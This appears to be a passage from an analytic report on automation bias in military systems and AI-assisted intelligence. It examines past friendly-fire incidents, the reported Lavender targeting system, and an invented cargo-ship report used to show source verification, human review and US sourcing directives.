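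The Navy's own short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is less complete. It lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention faulty equipment, so someone who read only the summary would think that only people had failed. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis, and another said that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet.

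### Israel's reported use of Lavender

The evidence about Lavender is much weaker, because it consists of a press investigation and an official denial. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war that began in October 2023.

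According to Abraham, the army approved wide use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. If that rate held throughout, the full list would wrongly include about 3,700 people. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, or people with the same name as a militant.

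The sources said that the army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind the names of junior militants. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and check that the target meets the requirements of international law.

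The two accounts of the software may be partly compatible, since a database can also contain scores. But they contradict each other on general practice. The army says that analysts examine each target independently, while the sources describe this review as a quick formality. No official investigation appears to have settled the matter, and the public can't see records of how long officers spent on each name. The six sources' first-hand experience gives their account weight, but they may not have known what every unit did.

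If the sources are right, automation bias only partly explains the approvals. Rogers had under a minute because an aircraft was approaching his ship, but nothing comparable forced an officer to approve a strike on a man at home within 20 seconds. Commanders had apparently decided that a quick check was enough, so an officer who approved the names may have been following orders, whatever he thought of the software.

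### Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. The two systems can do nearly the same things without human help:

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the crew to identify each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
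| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The Army and Navy treated different modes as normal. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

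Training reinforced the difference between the Army and the Navy. Army crews practised routines, while a 1991 Navy training manual told sailors that IFF might be broken and made them responsible for judgment. Inadequate training can also make a semi-automatic mode less protective than it sounds, because the operator still presses the button but adds no independent judgment. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who wrote that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

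The comparison shows that an organisation can encourage or discourage over-trust in similar equipment, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot crews were defending against missiles on a battlefield crowded with friendly aircraft, while the Vincennes was near an airfield that airliners and fighters shared. The accidents are too few, and their conditions too different, to separate the effect of training from that of the mission.

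The Navy manual also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not give the correct reply. This rule is hard to reconcile with the manual's warning about IFF. It makes sense for a ship that one missile could cripple, but it also means that a broken IFF set can make a friendly jet a target. The manual was already 33 years old when the Gettysburg fired, so it may not describe current orders, but a crew that followed it could have made the same mistake.

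Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis did in 1988 when they write that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It correctly recorded the airliner's climb and IFF code, but people had to work out what these meant. The code suggested an airliner but didn't prove it, since Iranian military aircraft could use the same kind of code.

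Their study, published in November 2024, warned that a preference for human judgment would not eliminate accidents. A month later, the Gettysburg fired on the two jets. The incident supports that warning, and the Gettysburg's crew had less accurate information than the Vincennes crew did.

### Whether over-trust explains the accidents

The right amount of reliance on the machine differed between these incidents. The Vincennes crew believed the airliner was descending, and relying more on the Aegis display would have corrected them. The Patriot crews might have spared the Tornado and the F/A-18 by relying less on the system's classifications, if they had found another source to consult. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know that their IFF was failing. They would not have learned this from general advice to be sceptical of machines, which could even have made them doubt the parts that worked.

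Degraded equipment is a strong explanation for the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents, because in both cases identification friend or foe (IFF) performed badly and data did not flow properly between units. The Defense Science Board had called for better IFF and information sharing almost 20 years before the Gettysburg incident. Equipment explains less about the Vincennes accident, where several consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

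Poor displays matter most in the Vincennes case, because the screens the captain was watching did not show altitude. The board also listed Patriot's displays among the parts of the system poorly suited to the 2003 war. Still, the Vincennes officer had the right figure in front of him. A clearer screen might have helped, but it would not have ensured that he read the figure.

Fatigue has the least support as an explanation. Crist mentioned fatigue and stress as possible influences on the crew member who reported the descent. The Gettysburg investigation noted that fatigue might have played a role, according to RecentlyHeard's repost of a Business Insider account. The general link between tiredness and mistakes doesn't establish that fatigue caused these errors.

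The crews in all three American cases expected an attack. The Vincennes crew expected a fighter, Patriot crews had trained to expect missiles, and the Gettysburg had just faced a Houthi attack. These expectations also help explain which errors people noticed. On the Vincennes, word of a signal that suggested an F-14 spread quickly, but a suggestion that the aircraft was commercial changed nothing. Doctrine that required crews to treat unidentified aircraft as enemies had a similar effect.

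It was reasonable to expect an attack. The Vincennes was already under threat from armed boats, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. The mistake was to treat that expectation as evidence about a particular aircraft.

Accident investigations also provide little evidence of how often the same habits save lives. Patriot crews who reacted quickly and trusted their screens also engaged nine real ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. To tell whether those habits were too risky overall, investigators would need to compare the shootdowns with occasions when similar crews correctly fired or held their fire. A good first case would be the third jet, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not shoot at.

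## How to verify the sources of a threat report

Patriot crews had seconds to decide and little to check their screens against. An officer with a written report about a slow cargo ship usually has more time and more evidence to look at. Suppose this invented report about the Jade Heron arrives:

> The Chinese cargo ship Jade Heron is heading for a Gulf port with aluminium tube for centrifuges. A navy has searched the ship for weapons before. The buyer is a front for a nuclear weapons program. Confidence is high.

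Some of this may be true and some false, so the officer shouldn't accept or reject it whole. A careful check has six steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Trace each claim to raw reporting.
3. Grade the source and the information separately.
4. Look for independent corroboration.
5. Look for evidence against the claim.
6. State the confidence that remains, and the gaps.

The report's first sentence contains three claims: the ship is heading for a Gulf port, it is carrying aluminium tube, and the tube is for centrifuges. The first two are easy to confirm, and a hurried reader may feel that confirming them also confirms the third.

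Tracing a claim means opening the original intercept, image or document, not another report that summarises it. Checking the claim word by word then shows which parts the source supports. For example, if a report claims that a shipment contains aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the manifest may list "aluminium tube" on line 3 with no reference to centrifuges. This check guards against the mistake made by doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, who often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

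An officer looking for corroboration should ask where each further report got its information, because several reports may repeat the same original report. To look for evidence against the claim, the officer can start by listing what they would expect to find if the explanation were innocent. If the tube is for irrigation, there should be a farm, a contract and an order for fittings.

In 2002, most US agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that and better suited to rockets, and they were right about the rockets. The tubes were real and the reporting on them was largely accurate, so recognising the error required knowledge of centrifuges, and tracing the claim to its source would not have exposed it.

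### The Admiralty scale

Many military and police organisations grade raw reporting with the Admiralty scale, named after the department that ran the British navy. A letter describes the source and a number describes the information:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
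| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. If a port official who has been right for years repeated a far-fetched rumour about the Jade Heron, the report would be graded B5. If a known liar gave the ship's sailing time and harbour cameras confirmed it, the report would be graded E1.

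A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, so circular reporting could raise the port official's rumour from 5 to 1 without any new evidence.

### Why a chatbot can't have a grade

The letter grade sums up a source's access to the facts and its past record. Unlike the port official, who can see the dock, a chatbot has no access to the Jade Heron's hold. Its claims about the cargo come from the manifest, the intercepts, the web and its training text, or are fabricated. The analyst should find the document behind the claim and grade that.

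A chatbot's record is a poor guide to its next answer. The same model may copy a line from a shipping manifest correctly and then misjudge what the tube listed there is for. If it earned a B for reliability by translating 50 manifests well, readers might apply that B to its guess about centrifuges. The developer may also replace the model next month, and even with the same model, rewording a question can change the answer.

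Even a grade of F for the chatbot implies that a source exists. If no document supports the claim about centrifuges, analysts should say so in the report.

A model's measured error rate on a particular task is more useful than a letter grade. If an agency finds that its model misread 3 of 200 test manifests, for example, readers can judge how far to trust the model's reading of a manifest, though not its assessment of the buyer.

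### What Directives 203 and 206 require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets nine standards for their analysis in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives.

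The Jade Heron report fails all four of these. "Aluminium tube" is information from a manifest and "for centrifuges" is a judgment, but the report runs them together. It also mentions no other use for the tube.

Directive 203 gives words of likelihood fixed meanings, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can't put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so a compliant report might read: "The tube is unlikely to be for centrifuges. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not seen the order."

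The scale of probability terms starts at 1%, so it has no accurate term for rarer threats. If 1 in 1,000 ships like the Jade Heron carried weapons parts, the nearest term would be "almost no chance", which covers 1–5% and would overstate the danger at least tenfold. A commander deciding whether to board would find "1 in 1,000" more useful.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for an authorised reader to find it. They should cite the most original source that is suitable for analysis. They must also describe what affects each source's quality, such as its access, its age or a possible motive to deceive.

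The directive strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, which should include where they genuinely corroborate one another and where they conflict. For the Jade Heron, an honest summary would read: "We have one manifest, which does not state the tube's use, and one intercept, which does not mention weapons."

ODNI wrote these rules before chatbots, but one of them suits chatbots well. If an analyst cites something the agency doesn't routinely store, such as a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

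However, Directive 206 applies only to types of analytic product on a central list, and agencies nominate their own products for that list. It also allows exemptions. Nobody has said publicly whether the 2026 report on the Chinese ship was a listed product. If it wasn't, the directive may not have required its author to cite the manifest.

### Rules on AI-assisted reports

In December 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Standard 206-01, which explains how to cite public and commercial information. It was the first version to cover AI, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* (open-source intelligence). Analysts must give enough detail about an AI tool for readers to judge what it contributed. When a data company resells information from elsewhere, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes made to the information since.

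*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, published by Babel Street, a company that sells data tools, gives a sample citation for a generative AI source. The citation names the platform and quotes the whole prompt. Quoting the prompt is a good idea because readers can then check whether it asked a leading question.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, treating its training data as the source's access to information and its accuracy rate as the source's reliability. The comparison works fairly well for a detector that classifies satellite images, but badly for a chatbot answering a question about one ship, because no amount of training text gives it access to that ship's cargo. Citing the tool is still right, provided the report also cites the ship's manifest.

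Practitioners have welcomed the standard. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer, told Federal News Network that it applies across the intelligence agencies and to analysis that combines open and secret sources. Under the standard, agencies should also limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Web claims that a chatbot puts into a report seem to fit that description.

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, and staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI.

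The duty to tell recipients does not apply if operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it. The directive also mostly exempts free public AI tools, as long as people follow other laws and policies when using them. An analyst who pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot would almost certainly break those policies and lose the exemption.

Directive 505 also takes its minimum safeguards from the now-revoked National Security Memorandum 25, so it is unclear which safeguards still bind the agencies. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a new policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

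The most detailed labelling rule is in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A label would have to state that AI was used, name the system and its task, and say whom to ask about it. The label would have to stay prominent for everyone who later handles the data on an intelligence system. The Intelligence Committee advanced the bill by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*.

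Naming the task that AI performed matters because AI will soon play some part in most reports. If reports carry the same label whether a chatbot corrected the grammar or identified a ship's cargo, readers will learn to ignore the label. The label "AI identified the cargo" would have given the officers planning to board the Chinese ship a reason to open the manifest.

The bill's labels might not have reached those officers, though. The labels would apply to intelligence useful for targeting "with lethal effects", and a boarding party is not meant to kill anyone. Congress could fix this by extending them to intelligence for any operation that uses armed force.

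The bill would also write most of Directive 203's standards into law for reports that combine several kinds of intelligence. Such reports would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties and alternatives, unless they were shorter than 300 words or written for the president's daily briefing. The exemption for short reports is understandable, but urgent warnings are often short, and the four sentences about the Jade Heron would be exempt.

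The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes more money for frontier AI models and a chief AI officer, but does not mention a labelling rule. The two chambers would have to agree on a text before any labelling rule became law.

*Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a stricter system for official documents. Writers would disclose their use of generative AI, cite every generated passage and certify that a person had verified it. The certificate could do harm if people sign it out of habit without checking the text, because readers would trust the text more than an unsigned draft. The certificate should name the document that the person checked the text against.

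### How consistently analysts apply grades and standards

There is little public evidence on this, and much of it is old. US Army researchers who studied the Admiralty scale in the 1960s and 1970s found that people tended to give the source and the information matching grades, such as B2, which defeats the purpose of grading them separately. Officers also differed widely in how likely they thought a report with a given grade was to be true.

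Words of likelihood can also mean different things to different people. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Directive 203's fixed percentages for such words are a sensible response, but they help only readers who know them, so it would be safer to print them in the report.

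ODNI also has a scale for rating finished reports against Directive 203. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether it is reliable (two raters would give a report the same score) and valid (a higher score means better analysis). Directive 203 requires agencies to review their own products, so they should have the data to test reliability. They could have two people independently rate the same hundred reports.

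The second question is harder. An analyst could cite the Jade Heron's manifest properly, discuss an alternative and use the right words for uncertainty, but still misunderstand line 3. A rater who didn't open the manifest would give the report a good score.

Officers shouldn't treat a grade as a measurement. A grade of "B2" is less informative than a sentence such as "The shipping company supplied the manifest, and its last ten were accurate," because an officer can check who supplied the manifest and whether the earlier ones were accurate.

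### Provenance records, links and automated checks

A provenance record attached to each claim could make tracing much faster. For the claim about the Jade Heron's tube, the record would list the manifest and line, the model and prompt, and everyone who later changed the wording. An officer who opened it could see that the tube's use was blank on the manifest and that a headquarters had cut the words "suitable for".

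A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a record of a claim's sources since a particular person or program signed it, but not that the claim is true, because software can also sign a hallucination. The record may also disappear if someone retypes the claim in a new document, and parts of it may be too secret for some readers. Directive 206 already lets analysts omit secret details from a citation if readers with the right access can still find the source.

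Links to the exact passage are simpler and probably more useful. An officer can read the evidence in seconds if the link opens at the cited line, instead of searching a 60-page file for it. But Fan and colleagues' tests with web search showed that a working link may lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim.

Software can also check whether a passage supports a claim. Fan and colleagues' checker disagreed with people about 12% of the time. Suppose a program is wrong that often and checks a report with 20 claims, four of them unsupported. On average, it would flag 3.5 of the four unsupported claims and 1.9 of the 16 supported ones, so an analyst would read five or six passages instead of 20.

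That is a real saving, but the program could still miss something. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the four unsupported claims is:

1 − 0.88⁴ = 0.40

A 40% chance of a miss is acceptable when software sorts claims for a person to read, but not when the missed claim could be the reason for a boarding. A person should always read the passage behind that claim. The real chance of a miss could be higher or lower, because 12% is an average and the program may be worse at one kind of error. If the checker and the chatbot share a model, they may also misread line 3 in the same way.

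No program can check a claim against a document it doesn't have. Suppose a manifest includes a tube, and the contract showing that the tube is for irrigation is in another agency's files. A program that has only the manifest may correctly report that the manifest doesn't list the tube's purpose, but it can't supply the missing information.

### Checking the Jade Heron report

The invented report contains five claims. The times below are also invented and apply to an officer who can open all of the raw reporting from one desk.

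| Claim | Raw reporting behind it | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship is heading for a Gulf port | Position broadcasts and a patrol aircraft's photograph | Supported | 5 |
| It is carrying aluminium tube | Manifest, line 3 | Supported | 5 |
| The tube is for centrifuges | None; line 3 leaves the use blank | No support | 10 |
| A navy has searched the ship before | A record about the Jade Heron 2 | Wrong ship | 10 |
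| The buyer is a front for a weapons program | An intercept of the buyer complaining about late delivery | No support | 15 |

Splitting the report takes another five minutes, so the whole trace takes 50 minutes. The second step, tracing, exposes the error. If the officer starts with the centrifuge claim, because the boarding depends on it, the officer has the answer after 15 minutes.

Grading adds little here. The manifest might deserve a B2 as evidence that the tube was present, but the claim about centrifuges has no source to grade. An officer who gave the whole report a B2 without tracing its claims to their sources would have hidden the fact that this one had none.

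The trace doesn't prove that the ship is innocent, because a smuggler could leave line 3 blank on purpose or write "irrigation" on it. To settle the question, the officer could ask for the purchase order and have a centrifuge specialist check the tube's alloy and dimensions, which might take several hours. The patrol aircraft can't help because it can't see inside the hold.

After 50 minutes, the officer could replace the report with this one:

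> The Jade Heron is heading for a Gulf port with 40 bundles of aluminium tube. The manifest does not state the tube's use. We have no reporting that connects the tube or the buyer to a weapons program. We have not seen the purchase order.

The real check on the Chinese ship may have taken longer. The material on the manifest came from a headquarters in Hawaii, so whoever checked it may have had to wait for a reply. If the chatbot had misread a technical entry, the officer might also have needed a specialist.

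### When there is little time

The obvious objection is that a real threat won't wait for a purchase order. Directive 203 accepts this to some extent, because it requires analysis to arrive in time for people to act on it and lets analysts adapt the standards to their deadline. An officer can do the same by matching the depth of the check to what would happen if the report were false:

| Action | Harm if the report is false | Check before acting |
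|---|---|---|
| Watch the ship from the air | Wasted flying hours | Confirm which ship it is |
| Question the captain by radio | Some annoyance | Trace the main claim |
| Board the ship | A diplomatic incident, possibly deaths | Trace every claim, look for independent corroboration and ask a specialist for innocent explanations |
| Fire on the ship | Deaths | All of the above, plus a fresh look at the ship |

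A simple formula shows why the checks differ. Let *p* be the chance that the report is false, *c* the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* the harm of acting on a false report, and *D* the harm of delay if the report is true. If the check never rejects a true report, it is worth doing when:

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose the report is as likely to be false as true and the check catches 80% of false reports. If a mistaken boarding does 100 units of harm, the check is worthwhile unless delaying the response to a true report would do more than 80. If a mistaken surveillance flight does one unit of harm, that limit falls to 0.8, so the aircraft should take off straight away.

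The aircraft also reduces the risk of waiting while the officer traces the claims. A cargo ship doing 14 knots travels only 14 nautical miles in an hour, and a crew overhead can report any change of course. There is less time if the ship is about to reach port, but the officer should check that too, because the urgency is also one of the report's claims.

There is no time to verify sources when a missile is a minute away. People have to do the checking beforehand, by measuring how often the software misclassifies friendly aircraft and making sure that crews know when their equipment is faulty. The U.S. Senate bill would also fund research into how AI could contribute to accidental escalation, including when there is no time for independent verification.

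Directive 206 allows an agency to send an urgent report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. That is reasonable for keeping people informed, but a boarding based on the report could end weeks before the sources arrive. The first version should mark the claims nobody has traced yet. An officer who saw "not traced" beside "for centrifuges" could send the aircraft but hold back the boarding party.

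## When human review catches errors

In human review, a person checks a machine's output before anyone passes it on or acts on it. Its value depends heavily on what an organisation gives its reviewers. The officer who traced the claims about the Jade Heron had the manifest, the intercept and most of an hour. A reviewer who receives only the finished report can question its logic, but can't discover that line 3 of the manifest is blank.

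### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time, the right skills and the authority to stop the process, and has to form a judgment independently. If any one of these conditions is missing, an error can get through.

Access means being able to open the raw reporting and, for an AI-assisted report, the prompt and the chatbot's full answer. Reviewers also need enough time to do the checks. A reviewer who must clear 60 reports in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, but the officer needed 15 minutes to split up the Jade Heron report and check only its centrifuge claim. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, which left them time to check almost nothing.

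A reviewer who opens the manifest but doesn't know what kind of tube a centrifuge needs may see nothing wrong. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. An agency could therefore keep the same number of reviewers for years while their checks got worse.

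The order in which a reviewer reads things also affects what they notice. A reviewer who reads "aluminium tube for centrifuges" before opening the manifest will probably look for signs of centrifuges, when they might have seen an ordinary cargo with one blank entry if they had opened the manifest first.

Minab shows why reviewers need the power to hold a report until someone answers their objection. The analyst who reportedly noticed in 2019 that the building had changed did what a reviewer should do, but recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database. Commanders also have to tolerate some unnecessary holds, or reviewers will stop holding reports.

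### Why three reviewers may be no better than one

Suppose three people review each report and each catches half of all errors. If they work independently, the share of errors that gets past all three is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If the second and third reviewers defer to the first, they catch no more errors, and 50% get through. The table adds two cases, one in between and one beyond.

| How the reviewers work | Calculation | Errors that get through |
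|---|---|---|
| All three check independently | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| The second and third defer half the time | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 28% |
| The second and third always defer | 0.5 × 1 × 1 | 50% |
| All three count on the others, and each catches only 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51% |

In the last row, three reviewers do slightly worse than one careful reviewer. The report carries three signatures in every case, so a commander can't tell from them which row applies. A list of the documents each reviewer opened would be more informative.

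Reviewers can also miss the same errors without deferring to anyone. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches half of all errors, but 36.5% now get past all three reviewers, and nearly all of those are hard. A misunderstanding about zirconium, for example, is harder to catch than a wrong ship's name. Adding a third reviewer with the same background as the first two would do little to catch it, but one specialist might catch it at once.

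Adding reviewers also stops more true reports. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true reports and any one reviewer can stop a report, three independent reviewers will stop about 14% of them. That may be acceptable for an armed boarding, where reviewers who reject a report usually ask for more evidence, but not for a warning about an incoming drone.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

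Recording their own judgment before they see the AI's output can help reviewers stay independent. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, and they took no longer.

However, they were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Writing an answer down seems to make people more attached to it, so the method can replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion.

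Recording an answer before seeing the machine's doesn't remove automation bias. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and some still gave up a correct answer when the machine was wrong.

For an intelligence report, the officer could give a second analyst the manifest and ask "What is this ship carrying?" without showing them the first analyst's answer. If the second analyst writes "tiles, packaging equipment and some tube", the officer knows that the centrifuge claim needs explaining. This takes more work than asking the second analyst to read the draft, so it makes most sense for the claim that would justify the boarding.

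### Forcing people to think

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's suggestions. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates without losing the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One design asked participants to decide before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

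Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with screens that showed only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help.

The low ratings matter because the Pentagon's January strategy rewards usage. A program manager who adds a 30-second pause could make the tool safer but less popular, and lose money as a result.

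### Accountability, training and a second crew member

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in a simulated flight task like the one in their 1999 study. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable made no difference, perhaps because they were already used to being accountable. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots tend to feel responsible.

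Experiments suggest that putting a second officer beside the first is a weak safeguard. Skitka and colleagues compared students working alone with students working in pairs, and the pairs were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. A later experiment with two-pilot crews also found no clear benefit. These pairs shared a screen and a task, so the results don't rule out a benefit from a second person who works separately.

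In the experiment with pairs, teaching students specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check anything when the machine gives no instruction.

Seeing an automated aid fail may teach people more than being warned that it can. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told it could fail. But they still didn't check everything they should have, and the sample was small.

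### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score could help a reviewer decide which predictions to check. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by asking people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When the screen showed the model's confidence, people followed its high-confidence predictions more and its low-confidence ones less, as they should, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Distrusting a low-confidence prediction helps only if the person has knowledge that the model lacks, and the participants had little.

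An intelligence reviewer may have more to add, such as information from a contract that wasn't available to the model. But a confidence score can help only if it tracks the model's accuracy, and a chatbot's statements about its own confidence are an unreliable guide to that accuracy.

Explaining an AI's answers can increase over-reliance on them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law-school admission test, and the AI was about as accurate as the people.

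Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in 2023, in five experiments that asked 731 participants to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A line drawn through a difficult maze does this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

This probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. In the Jade Heron case, a paragraph on why aluminium tube suits centrifuges gives the reviewer more reason to believe the claim without a way to check it. A picture of line 3 beside the claim is more like the line drawn through the maze, because it lets the reviewer see the blank in seconds.

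### Planting errors on purpose

Rare errors are hard to catch partly because people stop expecting them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simplified version of baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Airports respond by using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the weapon wasn't there. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short periods of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The likely drawback is more false alarms, because people who expect to find something are more willing to report it.

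An intelligence agency could measure how well review works by planting known errors in draft reports. Ordinary records can't show this because they leave out the errors that everyone missed. Suppose the agency plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 30, or 75%. If they also catch 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 16 in all, so roughly four got through. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between about 60% and 86%, and the estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

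A planted error could end up in a real alert, much as NORAD's test data did in 1979. The agency would have to keep drafts containing planted errors off the system that sends reports to commanders, and withdraw every planted error whether or not a reviewer caught it.

### Why Directive 3000.09 does not reach this software

US rules require much less than these experiments would support. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

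Both definitions start from a weapon, so they cover a missile that searches for ships by itself but not an analyst's chatbot, even if its answer that the Jade Heron is carrying centrifuge parts leads to an armed boarding. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They blame the assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person takes the final step. They consider this mistaken because the software has already shaped the person's choices by then.

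The directive covers software that points out possible targets to an operator if the software is part of a weapon system but, oddly, can exclude software that does the same thing on a headquarters computer. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. News outlets don't seem to have reported the update by late October, but the Pentagon may still have issued it.

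The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording is broad enough for the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive, but does not require it to.

### What the revocation of NSM-25 changed

NSPM-11 also replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25 too. Losing that guidance mattered more for intelligence reports than losing the memorandum itself.

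That guidance, a framework for managing AI risks in national security, barred agencies from sending out intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. For uses it classed as high-impact, it also called for human oversight, clear accountability and training to prevent over-reliance on AI.

These rules were still formally in force when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in the spring, so revoking them in June can't have caused the episode. The warning rule might not have applied anyway. An analyst had asked the questions and sent out the report, so someone could argue that it wasn't based "solely" on AI. Almost any human involvement could weaken a rule worded this way.

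The revocation still removes a government-wide rule that Congress or an inspector general could have held agencies to. Some duties remain. For example, the intelligence agencies' own Directive 505 requires them to tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced the data they receive. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also called for a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of what was lost.

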